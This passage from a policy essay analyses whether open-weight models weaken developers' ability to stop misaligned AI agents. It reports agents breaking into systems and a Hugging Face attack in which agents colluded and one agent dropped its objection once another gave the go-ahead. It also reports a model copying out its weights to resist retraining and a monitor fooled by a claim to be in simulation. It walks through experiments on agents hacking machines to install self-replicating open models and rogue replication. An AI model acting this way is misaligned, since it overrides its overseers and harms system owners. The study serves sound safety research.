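They also involved unusual conditions. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these exercises can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. The misaligned agents that matter most for tethers may therefore be the ones developers run internally. Developers have the most direct custody of these agents, but their monitoring was patchy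 in 2026.

More importantly, none of these agents tried to get away from its developer. Anthropic reports that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the three incidents it disclosed in July, and Ball says the same of OpenAI's agents. The incidents therefore didn't test whether the custody tether would hold an agent that tried to leave. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) judged that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but couldn't make them robust against serious countermeasures. It expected this to change substantially within months.

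### Setting up an open model instead

An agent that wanted to leave a closed developer would have trouble taking its weights with it. Hintze (2026) notes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a language model can't normally read its own weights. The agent would have to break into the developer's storage, move a very large file unnoticed, and find enough accelerators to run the model. Hintze expects the size of current models to make their covert spread easy to detect.

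The agent could get around this by getting onto another machine, starting an open-weight model there, and giving it instructions. That model would keep running after the developer switched the agent off, even though no person had chosen to run it. This is the best argument that open weights undermine even the tethers on closed models, and there is experimental evidence that agents can do this.

The evidence comes from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a 2026 Palisade Research study by Air, Volkov and colleagues. In each run, a prompt told an agent on one machine to break into a second machine, which ran a deliberately flawed web application, and set up a working model there. The run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. Open models copied themselves. Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open model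 from Alibaba.

| Agent | Model it installed | Successes | Success rate without refusals | Success rate with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 | 80.6% of 36 runs | 72.5% of 40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 | 33.3% of 36 runs | 14.6% of 82 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 | 33.3% of 48 runs | 27.1% of 59 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 | 19.1% of 47 runs | 7.3% of 124 |

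Air and colleagues exclude refusals from their rates, which is reasonable for measuring ability. But refusals matter for estimating how often this would happen, and GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. The matching 33% rates for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B are also hard to compare, because the small Qwen model had a much smaller file to copy and worked in a different arrangement, in which one agent broke in and another did the copying. With so few runs, GPT-5.4's true rate could be between about 20% and 50%.

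The trend is more worrying than any single figure. Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded in 6% of runs, Opus 4.5 in 16%, and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in 81%. Opus 4.5 got control of the second machine every time it didn't refuse, but it usually failed to get the open model working. Since then, the models have improved mostly at ordinary technical work, which developers can't easily train away because they want their models to be good at it.

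Still, the experiment was much easier than a real attack would be. Each target had one simple flaw and none of the defences a company would normally have. The prompt named the machine to attack, and Air and colleagues had made sure that machine had suitable accelerators and enough disk space, which few servers on the internet have. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and able to run the model.

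OpenAI's agents reduced this doubt two months later, when they broke into real systems that people were defending. They also took over a customer's application at the cloud company Modal and used it as a base. An agent that can do that may be able to find somewhere to run at least a small open model. It could also rent a server, but that would bring back the service tether.

The study measured only whether agents can do this when told to. Air and colleagues cite the British AI Security Institute, which had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests even as models' measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers had trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the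 rate was 0.5%.

In a minority of successful runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, though nobody had suggested this. Because open weights can be downloaded, an agent installing an open model on another machine only has to copy over its instructions.

### What the agent would gain

The replacement would be less capable than the agent that installed it, because of the lag and because it would have to fit on whatever hardware the agent had found. In Palisade's tests this affects how fast the copies could spread. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

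average attempts per new copy = 1 ÷ p

Opus 4.6 needs about 1.2 attempts per successful copy. The Qwen3.5-122B copies made a further copy in 9% of attempts in the second generation and 6% in the third, again leaving out refusals, so they need about 11 and 17 attempts respectively. Once the developer switches off Opus, the spread becomes roughly ten times slower, but it can continue because an agent can keep trying. In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from machine to machine three times in 2 hours 41 minutes, using servers the researchers had rented in four countries.

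It is less clear whether the replacement would have the original agent's goals. Some goals are written in the agent's prompt and notes, which are easy to pass on. In the demonstration, each copy gave the original prompt to the next. Other goals are habits or preferences that training put into the weights, and the agent may be unable to describe them.

The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence that written goals can spread between different models. Agents on the internal research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol shared the message board and took up one another's projects. During the main part of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in. One agent objected that the attack was unauthorised, but dropped its objection when another posted a go-ahead. Others refused to take part, and some interfered with the transfer of private data.

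An agent could therefore plausibly recruit an open model with a well-written prompt. But the two models in OpenAI's case already had much in common, since both were OpenAI's and were working on the same kind of test. Qwen3.5-122B was less cooperative and refused 62% of the time in Palisade's first round. This is only a modest obstacle, since an agent can download a version with the refusals already removed.

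To pass on goals that aren't written down, the agent would have to train its replacement. Hintze tested several ways a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters could reproduce, including one in which a parent model teaches a child model with text the parent writes. The child learned its reproduction instructions almost exactly but only part of what the parent knew, and the process took billions of tokens and days of computing. He concludes that reproduction by teaching is, for now, technically and economically infeasible for large models.

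In his experiments with even smaller models, each generation trained the next, and whatever didn't affect survival gradually changed. In one lineage, 26 of the 100 facts in the model's inherited text had mutated after 300 steps. A goal that didn't help copies survive might change in the same way, although models this small are a poor guide to large ones. Copying a weight file avoids this drift, but the copied model would be Qwen and would have Qwen's habits.

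However, an agent wouldn't have to teach the replacement everything. It could fine-tune a capable open model on some of its own outputs, a method called distillation, which would be much cheaper. Hintze discusses but didn't test a related method, in which a model copies its weights and fine-tunes the copy.

Training can even pass on traits that aren't visible in the text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave one model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way. But the effect disappeared when the two models started from different base models, as Claude and Qwen do, so Claude would be unlikely to pass hidden traits to Qwen this way. It could still train Qwen on examples that openly show the desired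 behaviour.

Hidden inheritance is a greater danger within a single company, where many models share a base. That may be why, on 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and running both the model responsible for the break-in and the models derived from it.

An agent that set up a replacement would have much the same difficulty as its developer, because it would have to trust a model whose goals it couldn't fully check. It also wouldn't be there to correct mistakes. Whether a replacement is worth the risk depends on the agent's goal. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test that existed only on OpenAI's computers, so an open model running elsewhere could have helped them while they were active but would have had nothing to achieve after the shutdown. An agent trying to make money, or to stop its developer from doing something, could gain more from leaving a replacement behind.

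### How far open weights weaken the custody tether

Suppose that a misaligned agent has capability A and has managed to install the best open model before its developer switches it off. With C(t − L) as the capability of that open model, the shutdown still removes

A − C(t − L)

This difference is several months of progress for an agent built on a public frontier model, and more for one built on an unreleased model. It is even greater if the agent could find only enough hardware for a small open model.

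Anybody could already have downloaded the open model that remains and given it the same instructions, so it is not a new kind of threat. But the stronger agent could give it a better start by leaving it stolen passwords, access to other companies' machines, money, and programs that the open model couldn't have written. The keys that OpenAI's agents found on 19 July show that such leftovers can be useful to agents running on another model. This is a drawback of open weights, since without them only another agent that already had a model to run on could use the leftovers.

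The replacement also has no private owner to protect it. It runs on somebody else's machine, and the owner can disconnect it after noticing that an accelerator is busy for no good reason. Noticing could take days. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, whereas each copy in their experiment took 30 to 60 minutes to make.

The same comparison applies to the developer. A misaligned agent has little time to install anything if OpenAI's staff can pause it within 30 minutes of a prompt alert, but it could make hundreds of attempts if they take eight days. Even monitoring that fast won't catch everything. Anthropic found that its new monitors for blocking dangerous actions reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. But another kind, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed Mythos 5's attack because it accepted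 the model's claim to be in a simulation.

With open weights available, switching off a closed model may therefore no longer end an incident, but the developer can still remove the most capable agent involved. None of the agents in the 2026 incidents is known to have installed an open model. Their developers took between nine days and seven months to find the break-ins whose dates they have published. So far, slow detection has weakened the custody tether much more than open weights have.

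## The case for tethering only the most capable systems

Even if developers learn to stop their own agents within minutes, they will not be able to stop the agents that other people run on open models. Someone who accepts this can still answer the objection by arguing that untethered agents can do much less harm when stronger agents are working against them, so tethering matters most for the few most capable systems. The strength of this argument depends mostly on which danger one has in mind.

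### Fixed-level danger and relative danger

Some dangers begin at a fixed level of capability. Once a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, it can do so no matter how good other models are. Tethers can only delay these dangers, by about the lag L.

A relative danger depends on being stronger than everyone else. To take over a well-defended company's network and keep control of it, for example, an agent has to beat the people and AI systems trying to throw it out. If C(t) is the capability of the best tethered model and C(t − L) that of the best untethered one, what matters is the tethered side's lead:

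C(t) − C(t − L)

Closed models stay ahead of open-weight ones as long as they keep improving and nobody publishes or steals the best weights. Tethers can therefore hold off, for years, a danger that depends on relative capability, even as untethered agents improve, provided somebody uses the tethered systems for defence.

The threat from a model used for hacking depends partly on its own capability and partly on how it compares with the models defenders use. An old model can exploit an old flaw on a server that nobody updates, however capable the newest models are. But if the server's owner first uses a better model to find and fix flaws, the attacker needs a model more capable than the owner's.

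*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why leading AI companies might stay ahead even as their models' abilities spread. Better chips and training methods make it cheaper to train a model to any given standard. An image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021. But the same improvements let the biggest spenders train better models than before, so they usually discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones. Pilz and colleagues suggested that these companies use their lead to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, which is roughly what Anthropic did with Project Glasswing in 2026.

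The paper's basic model assumes that people can use only the AI models they have trained themselves. Open weights break this assumption by letting a small group run a model it could never have afforded to train. The leaders' only remaining advantages are their head start before open models catch up and whatever they gain from running more copies.

The lead can also stop mattering if an ability has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so later improvements hardly mattered. Scam emails may be close to such a ceiling. Once a message looks like one from the victim's boss, a better model can't make it much more convincing, and an open model will soon write it equally well. But in contests where only the better side wins, such as high-speed trading, even a small lead can matter a great deal.

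### How many agents a given number of chips can run

Numbers matter as well as capability, because a thousand agents can attack a thousand targets at once or try many ways into the same one. The usual unit for comparing computing power is the Nvidia H100, an accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model whose weights take up 1.4 terabytes, like Kimi K3, needs at least 18 of them, so 10,000 H100s would hold

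10,000 ÷ 18 ≈ 555 copies

H100s usually come in servers of eight. If each copy took up three whole servers, or 24 chips, there would be room for 416.

One copy can run several agents at once, because they can share the weights and each needs only its own working memory. Three servers have 1,920 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 520 after loading the weights. If each agent needed 10 gigabytes, one copy could run 52 agents, and all the copies together could run about 21,600, comparable to the staff of a large company working day and night. The 10 gigabytes is only a guess, and the real figure depends on the model's design and on how much text each agent has accumulated.

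An operator could run many more copies of a smaller model. Five copies of a 27-billion-parameter model fit on one H100, so 10,000 chips would hold 50,000. But extra copies only partly make up for lower ability. GLM-5.2 stalled partway through AISI's simulated networks despite a very large token allowance, and a thousand copies might all have stalled in the same place.

The leading developers have far more than 10,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the end of 2025. The last two columns below follow from them, allowing 24 chips per copy:

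| Who | Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval | Copies of a 1.4 TB model | Multiple of 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 72,600 | 174 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 66,000 | 158 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 49,600 | 119 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 41,500 | 100 |
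| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 25,600 | 62 |

The numbers of copies are rough because an H100-equivalent measures how fast chips calculate, not how much memory they have. The developers also need these chips for other work. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving users. But OpenAI could match 10,000 H100s with 0.6% of its total computing power.

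### How much untethered agents could gather

More than half of the world's AI computing power is outside the five laboratories in the table. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. The five laboratories account for about 6.1 million of them, or 38%. Untethered agents would need only about 0.1% of the remaining H100-equivalents to reach 10,000.

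Agents would have to pay for computing power or steal it. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that the cost of running a model is the only intrinsic limit on how far agents can multiply. He expects agents to compete so hard for honest freelance work that it pays little more than their running costs, and he thinks many will turn to crime because it can pay better. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip, 10,000 H100s would cost about $175 million a year. Buying them might cost $250 million, the value of a similar number of chips in one alleged smuggling case. A large criminal organisation might be able to raise this much, but an agent that earns $200 a week from blog posts could not.

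That case comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which has the best evidence on how much computing power people can gather in secret. It estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is 66 times the 10,000 in the example and slightly more than SpaceXAI had. Much of the uncertainty is about how many shipments investigators missed.

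The comparison shows that a secret network can become very large, but the smugglers had advantages that untethered agents would lack. They were people who could set up companies and sign for deliveries, and they sold into a grey market in a country where selling these chips is legal. The chips also went to many buyers, whereas a population of agents would have to gather the same number for itself and keep them running while others tried to shut it down. For the next year or two, 660,000 therefore seems more like an upper limit than a forecast.

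A small population of agents could in principle grow fast enough to overtake a laboratory in computing power. Suppose it started with 10,000 H100-equivalents and doubled that number every month, while OpenAI kept quadrupling its computing power every year, as it did in 2024 and 2025. The agents would catch up in about nine months. By then they would need almost 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. It is very hard to see how they could get that many without anyone noticing.

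Newer chips may also widen the gap. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in the year before November 2026, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold, presumably because the latest chips are especially good at running agents. The leading developers are likely to get those chips first, while untethered agents may have to use older or stolen ones.

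### METR's analysis of rogue replication

In November 2024, METR analyzed whether agents could spread without human help, which it called rogue replication. The analysis found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents, but its authors disagreed about whether relatively weak agents would ever get beyond 10,000 H100-equivalents of compute.

At the time, this was mostly a question about future models. Even in August 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) judged that models were far from able to replicate on their own. GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 2 hours 17 minutes, while replication was estimated to require the ability to complete tasks that take weeks.

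Models have since become much better at several things such a population would need to do. They now complete a sizable share of freelance projects and have broken into defended systems, and in tests they have hacked machines and set up working models on them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had the motive and the ability to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human knowing.

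There is much less evidence that agents could survive a serious attempt to remove them. Sourbut (2026) points out in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents have broken out of their test environments and into other people's systems, but that a full escape is still hypothetical. In early 2026, METR doubted that a rogue deployment could withstand strong countermeasures. Some agents also still have trouble getting money.

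A rogue frontier model would have trouble taking its own weights with it, so a large population of untethered agents is more likely to run on open models. Stronger tethered systems would have a better chance of containing those agents than of containing rogue frontier models.

The 10,000 figure has also become less alarming. It equaled 2.6% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2024, but only 0.6% a year later. The same number of agents could still do as much fixed-level harm as before, but they would be much less likely to overpower anyone with a frontier laboratory's resources.

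None of this requires eliminating untethered agents. Small groups of them, spread over many machines, might survive for years, as some criminal gangs do. For relative dangers, it is enough that they stay weaker than the systems opposing them.

### Few companies to bind

A rule limited to the most capable systems would apply to few companies, because training these systems takes so many chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators to train but only a few to run, so it is much harder to supervise everyone who can run a model than everyone who can train one.

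The five companies in the table probably have the most computing power, but they are not the only ones that matter. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that Epoch began with American developers partly because its researchers know them best, and that leading Chinese laboratories can be competitive with less computing power. A rule that covered both countries might apply to ten or so companies, while a general registry would have to track millions of agents. Some American states already have laws that single out the largest developers by revenue.

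OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If a developer couldn't or wouldn't stop a dangerous agent, another identifiable company could usually cut the power.

Another reason to focus on the most capable systems is that they do a growing share of AI research. METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models.

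If research speeds up most at companies with the strongest internal models, their lead over open models may grow. But a misaligned agent at such a company could sabotage the training or testing of the next model, which a hobbyist's agent cannot do. This makes the custody tether on research agents unusually valuable, even if tethers on shopping agents are pointless.

Open models can do AI research too, and untethered agents could use them to improve themselves. Barnett warns that models able to automate research could make rapid progress just by running, without a huge training cluster. But AI research requires chips for experiments, and untethered agents would have far fewer than their competitors.

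### When attack is easier than defence

The reply holds only if a stronger system can protect people from a weaker one, which isn't always true. A defender has to protect everything, because an attacker may need to find only one flaw. Pilz and colleagues mention that missiles probably favour attack, and suggest that some AI abilities will too. Even with a very good protein model, defenders might not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a slightly worse model.

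Biology is the hardest case because the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, defences such as vaccines take years, and one successful attack could be catastrophic. Tethered systems can help before an attack, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, but they can't reverse an outbreak by being more intelligent than the model that helped start it. Pilz and colleagues advise governments to watch for abilities that strongly favour attackers and to prepare to restrict their spread early.

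Barnett goes further and would stop developers from training such models at all. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, he argues, a government has to worry about every machine that could run it, and nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. If the model could also spread by itself, even extreme measures might fail. He cites a RAND report that considers disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the internet. Having stronger agents on its side does little to help a government prevent dangers of this kind.

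Attackers and defenders are more evenly matched in hacking. Epoch AI's team attacked Firefox cheaply with an open model but failed against Chrome. A defender can use a better model to find many flaws before an attacker does. Pilz and colleagues point out that when both sides' models are about equally good, the side with more chips can run more copies, or faster ones. A large lead in capability and number of copies can therefore plausibly outweigh an attacker's natural advantage, at least for maintained software.

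### Whether defenders can use the best systems

A stronger model protects only those who benefit from its work. When Hugging Face had to use an open model to investigate its break-in, some of the best systems in the world were on the attackers' side, and the company couldn't get help from comparable ones. This problem could get worse if developers keep more of their best models internal, as some are considering.

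Developers don't have to give everyone access to every model. When Mozilla fixed hundreds of Firefox flaws with help from Mythos Preview, anyone who installed the update benefited, whether or not they had access to the model. This approach works well for widely used software, but less well for a hospital with an intruder on its network, which needs a model to read the hospital's records that same night. Programmes that give vetted defenders access could meet this need if they are large and quick enough, and developers could arrange emergency access in advance.

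By contrast, Ball finds it plausible that people should want more open-weight models to "maximally empower our self-defense", because he thinks self-sovereign agents are coming whatever governments do. An open model with its safeguards removed can't refuse its owner in an emergency, and no company can withdraw it. The Hugging Face case supports this argument.

But an open model also gives attackers everything it gives defenders. Someone who defends a network with the best open model has, at most, the same capability as an attacker using it, whereas someone with the best closed model is several months ahead of that attacker. A stronger open model therefore helps people who can't get closed models and hurts those who can. Which effect is larger depends on how many potential victims are in each group and how many would set up and run an open model, which a small dental practice, for example,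 probably wouldn't.

Ball's suggestion is compatible with tethering the most capable systems, as long as the additional open models don't include the strongest one. If a developer published that model, L would fall to zero, and defenders would have to rely on having more chips.

### Power in a few companies

If safety depends on only a few companies controlling the strongest systems, those companies become very powerful. Computing power is already concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In another calculation, which Epoch AI calls naive, the two leading laboratories start with 20% of the world's computing power, increase theirs a third faster than the world as a whole, and have about 80% within five years.

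A company in that position could use its agents against competitors, customers or governments, and untethered agents on older models would be no match for them. Relative danger can also come from companies whose agents are tethered. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint and worries that they may use their own models to influence public opinion. He cites an AI company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics.

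This concentration comes mostly from the cost of chips and research, not from tethers, and the companies would keep their best weights private for commercial reasons anyway. But a law passed in the name of safety that stopped smaller companies from publishing their models would remove some of the competition.

The custody tether gives power to the company that holds the weights, while the legal tether gives courts and the public some power over that company. Tethering the most capable systems through custody alone would mean trusting a handful of executives. A better arrangement would make them liable for their agents and let outsiders inspect what they do.

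Outside inspection is still weak. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is legitimate, since leaked methods would shorten the lag, but the redactions leave readers unable to check the conclusions. A government inspector with access to the full evidence could reduce this conflict, although the government would also gain power.

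Someone who fears concentrated power more than misuse may reasonably reject the whole reply. One counterargument is that mistakenly releasing a model is harder to correct. Barnett classifies the influence of AI companies as reversible and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. A legislature can break up a company or change the liability rules, but it can't recall model weights that have been released. This argument gets weaker the longer a company has had overwhelmingly better AI than the legislature.

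### When the reply holds

A rough inequality brings these considerations together. Let N be the number of agents a side can run and q the amount of useful work each agent does. Let f be the share of the tethered side's agents that work on defence, and k the amount of defensive work it takes to cancel one unit of attacking work. Defence keeps up if

f × N(tethered) × q(tethered) > k × N(untethered) × q(untethered)

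Suppose the five laboratories have 6.1 million H100-equivalents between them, counting the chips their customers use, and that one of their agents does as much useful work as two untethered ones. The share of their computing power that would have to go to defence is then:

| Defensive work per unit of attack (k) | Against 10,000 H100-equivalents | Against 660,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% | 5% |
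| 10 | 0.8% | 54% |
| 100 | 8% | More than they have |

Nobody has measured k, and it surely varies from one kind of attack to another. The calculation also treats ability and numbers as interchangeable, which is only partly true. Still, it suggests that stronger systems could contain a population of 10,000 H100-equivalents even if attack were much easier than defence. They could contain a network as large as the chip smugglers' only if the attackers had little or no advantage.

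The inequality applies only to relative dangers, and only while the best weights stay private. A serious problem would arise if the developer of the most capable model published its weights, or if somebody stole the weights of a frontier model. Progress also has to continue, because if it stalled, open models would catch up and the advantage in q would disappear. And the tethered agents have to do what the defenders ask. If they are misaligned, a larger N and q make matters worse, so developers need to be able to detect and stop their own agents before anyone relies on those agents to stop others.

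## Whether tethers drive users to open weights, and whether open weights can be covered too

Tethers on closed models help only while people use those models. If a tether is too much of a nuisance, some users will switch to open models, and their agents may end up with fewer tethers than before. How many switch depends on how much better the closed models are and whether the open ones impose the same burden.

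### When a user leaves a closed model

Suppose a user wants an agent to do a task worth v dollars if it succeeds. Let s be the probability of success, τ the burden of the tether and h the extra trouble of running an open model, with τ and h both in dollars per task. The user does better with the closed model as long as

τ ≤ v × (s_closed − s_open) − (price_closed − price_open) + h

Amazon (2026) published figures that help to fill this in when it released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December. On software tasks that Amazon had kept out of Ergo's training, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 85.3% of the time and Ergo 65.4%. Ergo cost $1.41 a task. Amazon gives no cost for Opus, but Mozilla compared list prices in August and found an open model two index points behind Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price. At the same ratio, Opus would cost about $4.70 a task, or $3.29 more than Ergo. With h set to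 zero, the largest burden a user would accept is then:

| Value of a finished task | Extra value from Opus | Extra price | Largest acceptable burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1.99 | $3.29 | None, Ergo is already the better choice |
| $20 | $3.98 | $3.29 | $0.69 |
| $50 | $9.95 | $3.29 | $6.66 |
| $200 | $39.80 | $3.29 | $36.51 |

Some tethers cost much less than others. If registering an agent takes an hour of a $60-an-hour employee's time and the agent then does 1,000 tasks, registration costs 6 cents a task. If the employee has to spend five minutes approving each task, approval costs $5 a task, and anyone whose tasks are worth less than about $42 would do better to switch to Ergo.

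The price ratio is a guess, and the calculation overstates the closed model's advantage if failures are easy to spot, because the user can try again. If attempts are independent, a success costs $2.16 on average with Ergo ($1.41 ÷ 0.654) and $5.51 with Opus. The closed model's advantage is worth most when mistakes are hard to notice, or when the open model would fail on every attempt.

The advantage also varies by task. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Amazon measured 77.9% for the open Kimi K3.1 Pro and 75.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, so a user with that kind of work loses no performance by switching. On Amazon's private test of very long tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 72.6% and Ergo 20.5%. This pattern helps the case for tethers, because agents that work alone for a long time most need someone able to stop them, and their users have the most to lose by switching.

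The lag between closed and open models limits the burden because it keeps s_closed above s_open. Ergo already beats the previous generation of closed models on Amazon's software tasks, including GPT-5.5 at 55.3%. Once an open model matches Opus 5.5, users will have no reason to pay Opus's higher price, let alone accept a tether, unless Anthropic has released something better or open models are difficult to run.

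However, τ is the difference between the burden on closed models and the burden on open ones. If a bank asks every agent for credentials, as it would under Cowen and Pearson's scheme, a user can't avoid the requirement by switching models. Only tethers specific to closed models, such as a developer's monitoring of requests, give users a reason to switch.

### Who uses open models, and why

In Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The survey also shows that h is well above zero for many users, since 27% named infrastructure cost as a challenge and 23% named deployment complexity, while only 17% complained that the models weren't good enough.

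Spending data suggest much lower adoption. Fortune (2026) reported in August that 6.1% of the AI-buying businesses in data from the payments company Ramp paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. The figure leaves out companies that run the models themselves. It can also miss use by individual developers, since a developer who has experimented with an open model may work for a company that pays only for ChatGPT.

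Open models' share is higher still when measured by the amount of text processed. According to Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, their share on a gateway run by the software company Vercel rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Gateway customers can switch models easily, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most. Cheap models also tend to get routine work that involves a lot of text.

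The main reason for the growth seems to be price. One executive Gillin interviewed compared using frontier models for everything to "chartering a jet to cross the street". Zhang's *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (2026) reports that Alibaba charges overseas customers $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for its flagship Qwen3.8-Max. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before the more capable Kimi K3 came out.

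Some users also want control over their models. Amazon says its customers want to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. For a company with sensitive records, letting a model's developer see every request is a drawback of the custody tether. But open models don't always have the advantage on privacy, since 26% of the developers in Mozilla's survey named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge in using them.

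None of these sources mentions registration, identity checks or liability as a reason for switching. Few such rules exist yet, so this is weak evidence about how people would react to stricter tethers. It does suggest that a tether costing a few cents a task would affect switching much less than a price difference of several dollars. If that difference persists, tethers on closed models will cover a shrinking share of agents, even if nobody switches because of the tethers.

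### Evidence that restrictions push people away

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes the fullest case that restrictions push users elsewhere, though it is mainly about restrictions on open models. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users will turn to informal channels, foreign cloud companies and providers outside Western rules, where auditors can see less of what they do. The same reasoning could apply to a burdensome tether on closed models.

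The evidence is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that people will evade a ban when the goods are valuable enough, but a ban on buying chips is far more severe than a requirement to register an agent. Gomes also points to the more than two million public models on Hugging Face in 2025. That number grew while hardly anyone was restricting access to models, so it is weak evidence of what restrictions do.

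A third piece of evidence is a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. These employees were evading a rule, but public AI tools include closed services such as ChatGPT, so many may have been moving towards a custody tether rather than away from one.

Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks and argues only that displacement may cancel some of the gain. Gomes also predicts that supervised alternatives, such as subsidised access to monitored clouds, would keep more users within auditors' reach, though people set on evasion would still leave.

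A better test came in June 2026, when the American government restricted access to Anthropic's latest models by nationality. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that no government had ordered a developer to restrict access this way before, and the article suggested open models as an alternative for organisations that might lose access. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) reports that the government had lifted the controls by 9 July. Open models' share of traffic on Vercel's gateway rose over a period that includes these weeks, but it was already rising because of price. The episode gave foreign customers a good reason to keep an open model in reserve, but it doesn't show how many did.

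The clearest documented case of a user leaving closed models for an open one is Hugging Face, which switched because safeguards made American closed models useless for investigating a break-in at the company. In the formula, s_closed had fallen to almost zero. This suggests that developers should worry less about a tether's paperwork than about safeguards that block legitimate work.

Where users go matters as much as how many leave. A company that moves from Claude to a hosted copy of Qwen escapes Anthropic's monitoring, but its new host can still switch the agent off and a court can still find the company. Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, says it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. Most ordinary businesses that switch to open weights probably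 use hosted copies too. The serious loss occurs when someone moves to a private machine that nobody monitors.

### Reaching the release decision

If hosts and companies can still be held responsible for agents on open models, then the objection's third premise, that tethers bind only compliant deployments, depends partly on policy. A government can regulate the release of open models, the companies that host them and the people who run them.

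A developer has full control over a model only until its release. Özcan and colleagues would tie openness to evidence of safety, with several levels of access. Most models could stay fully open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was useful to science, the developer would let only credentialed researchers download it, much as the UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Other people could experiment in sandboxes without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these levels.

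Under verified access, a single recipient can still publish the weights. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights publicly about a week later. A sandbox avoids this problem because the user never gets a copy, but it takes away much of the independence that makes open weights attractive.

Developers could instead release a model in stages, first as a service and later as a download. Casper and colleagues explain that this lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and improve the safeguards before the download is available, or cancel it. They found no mention of staged deployment in the technical reports of 16 prominent open models, most of them language models.

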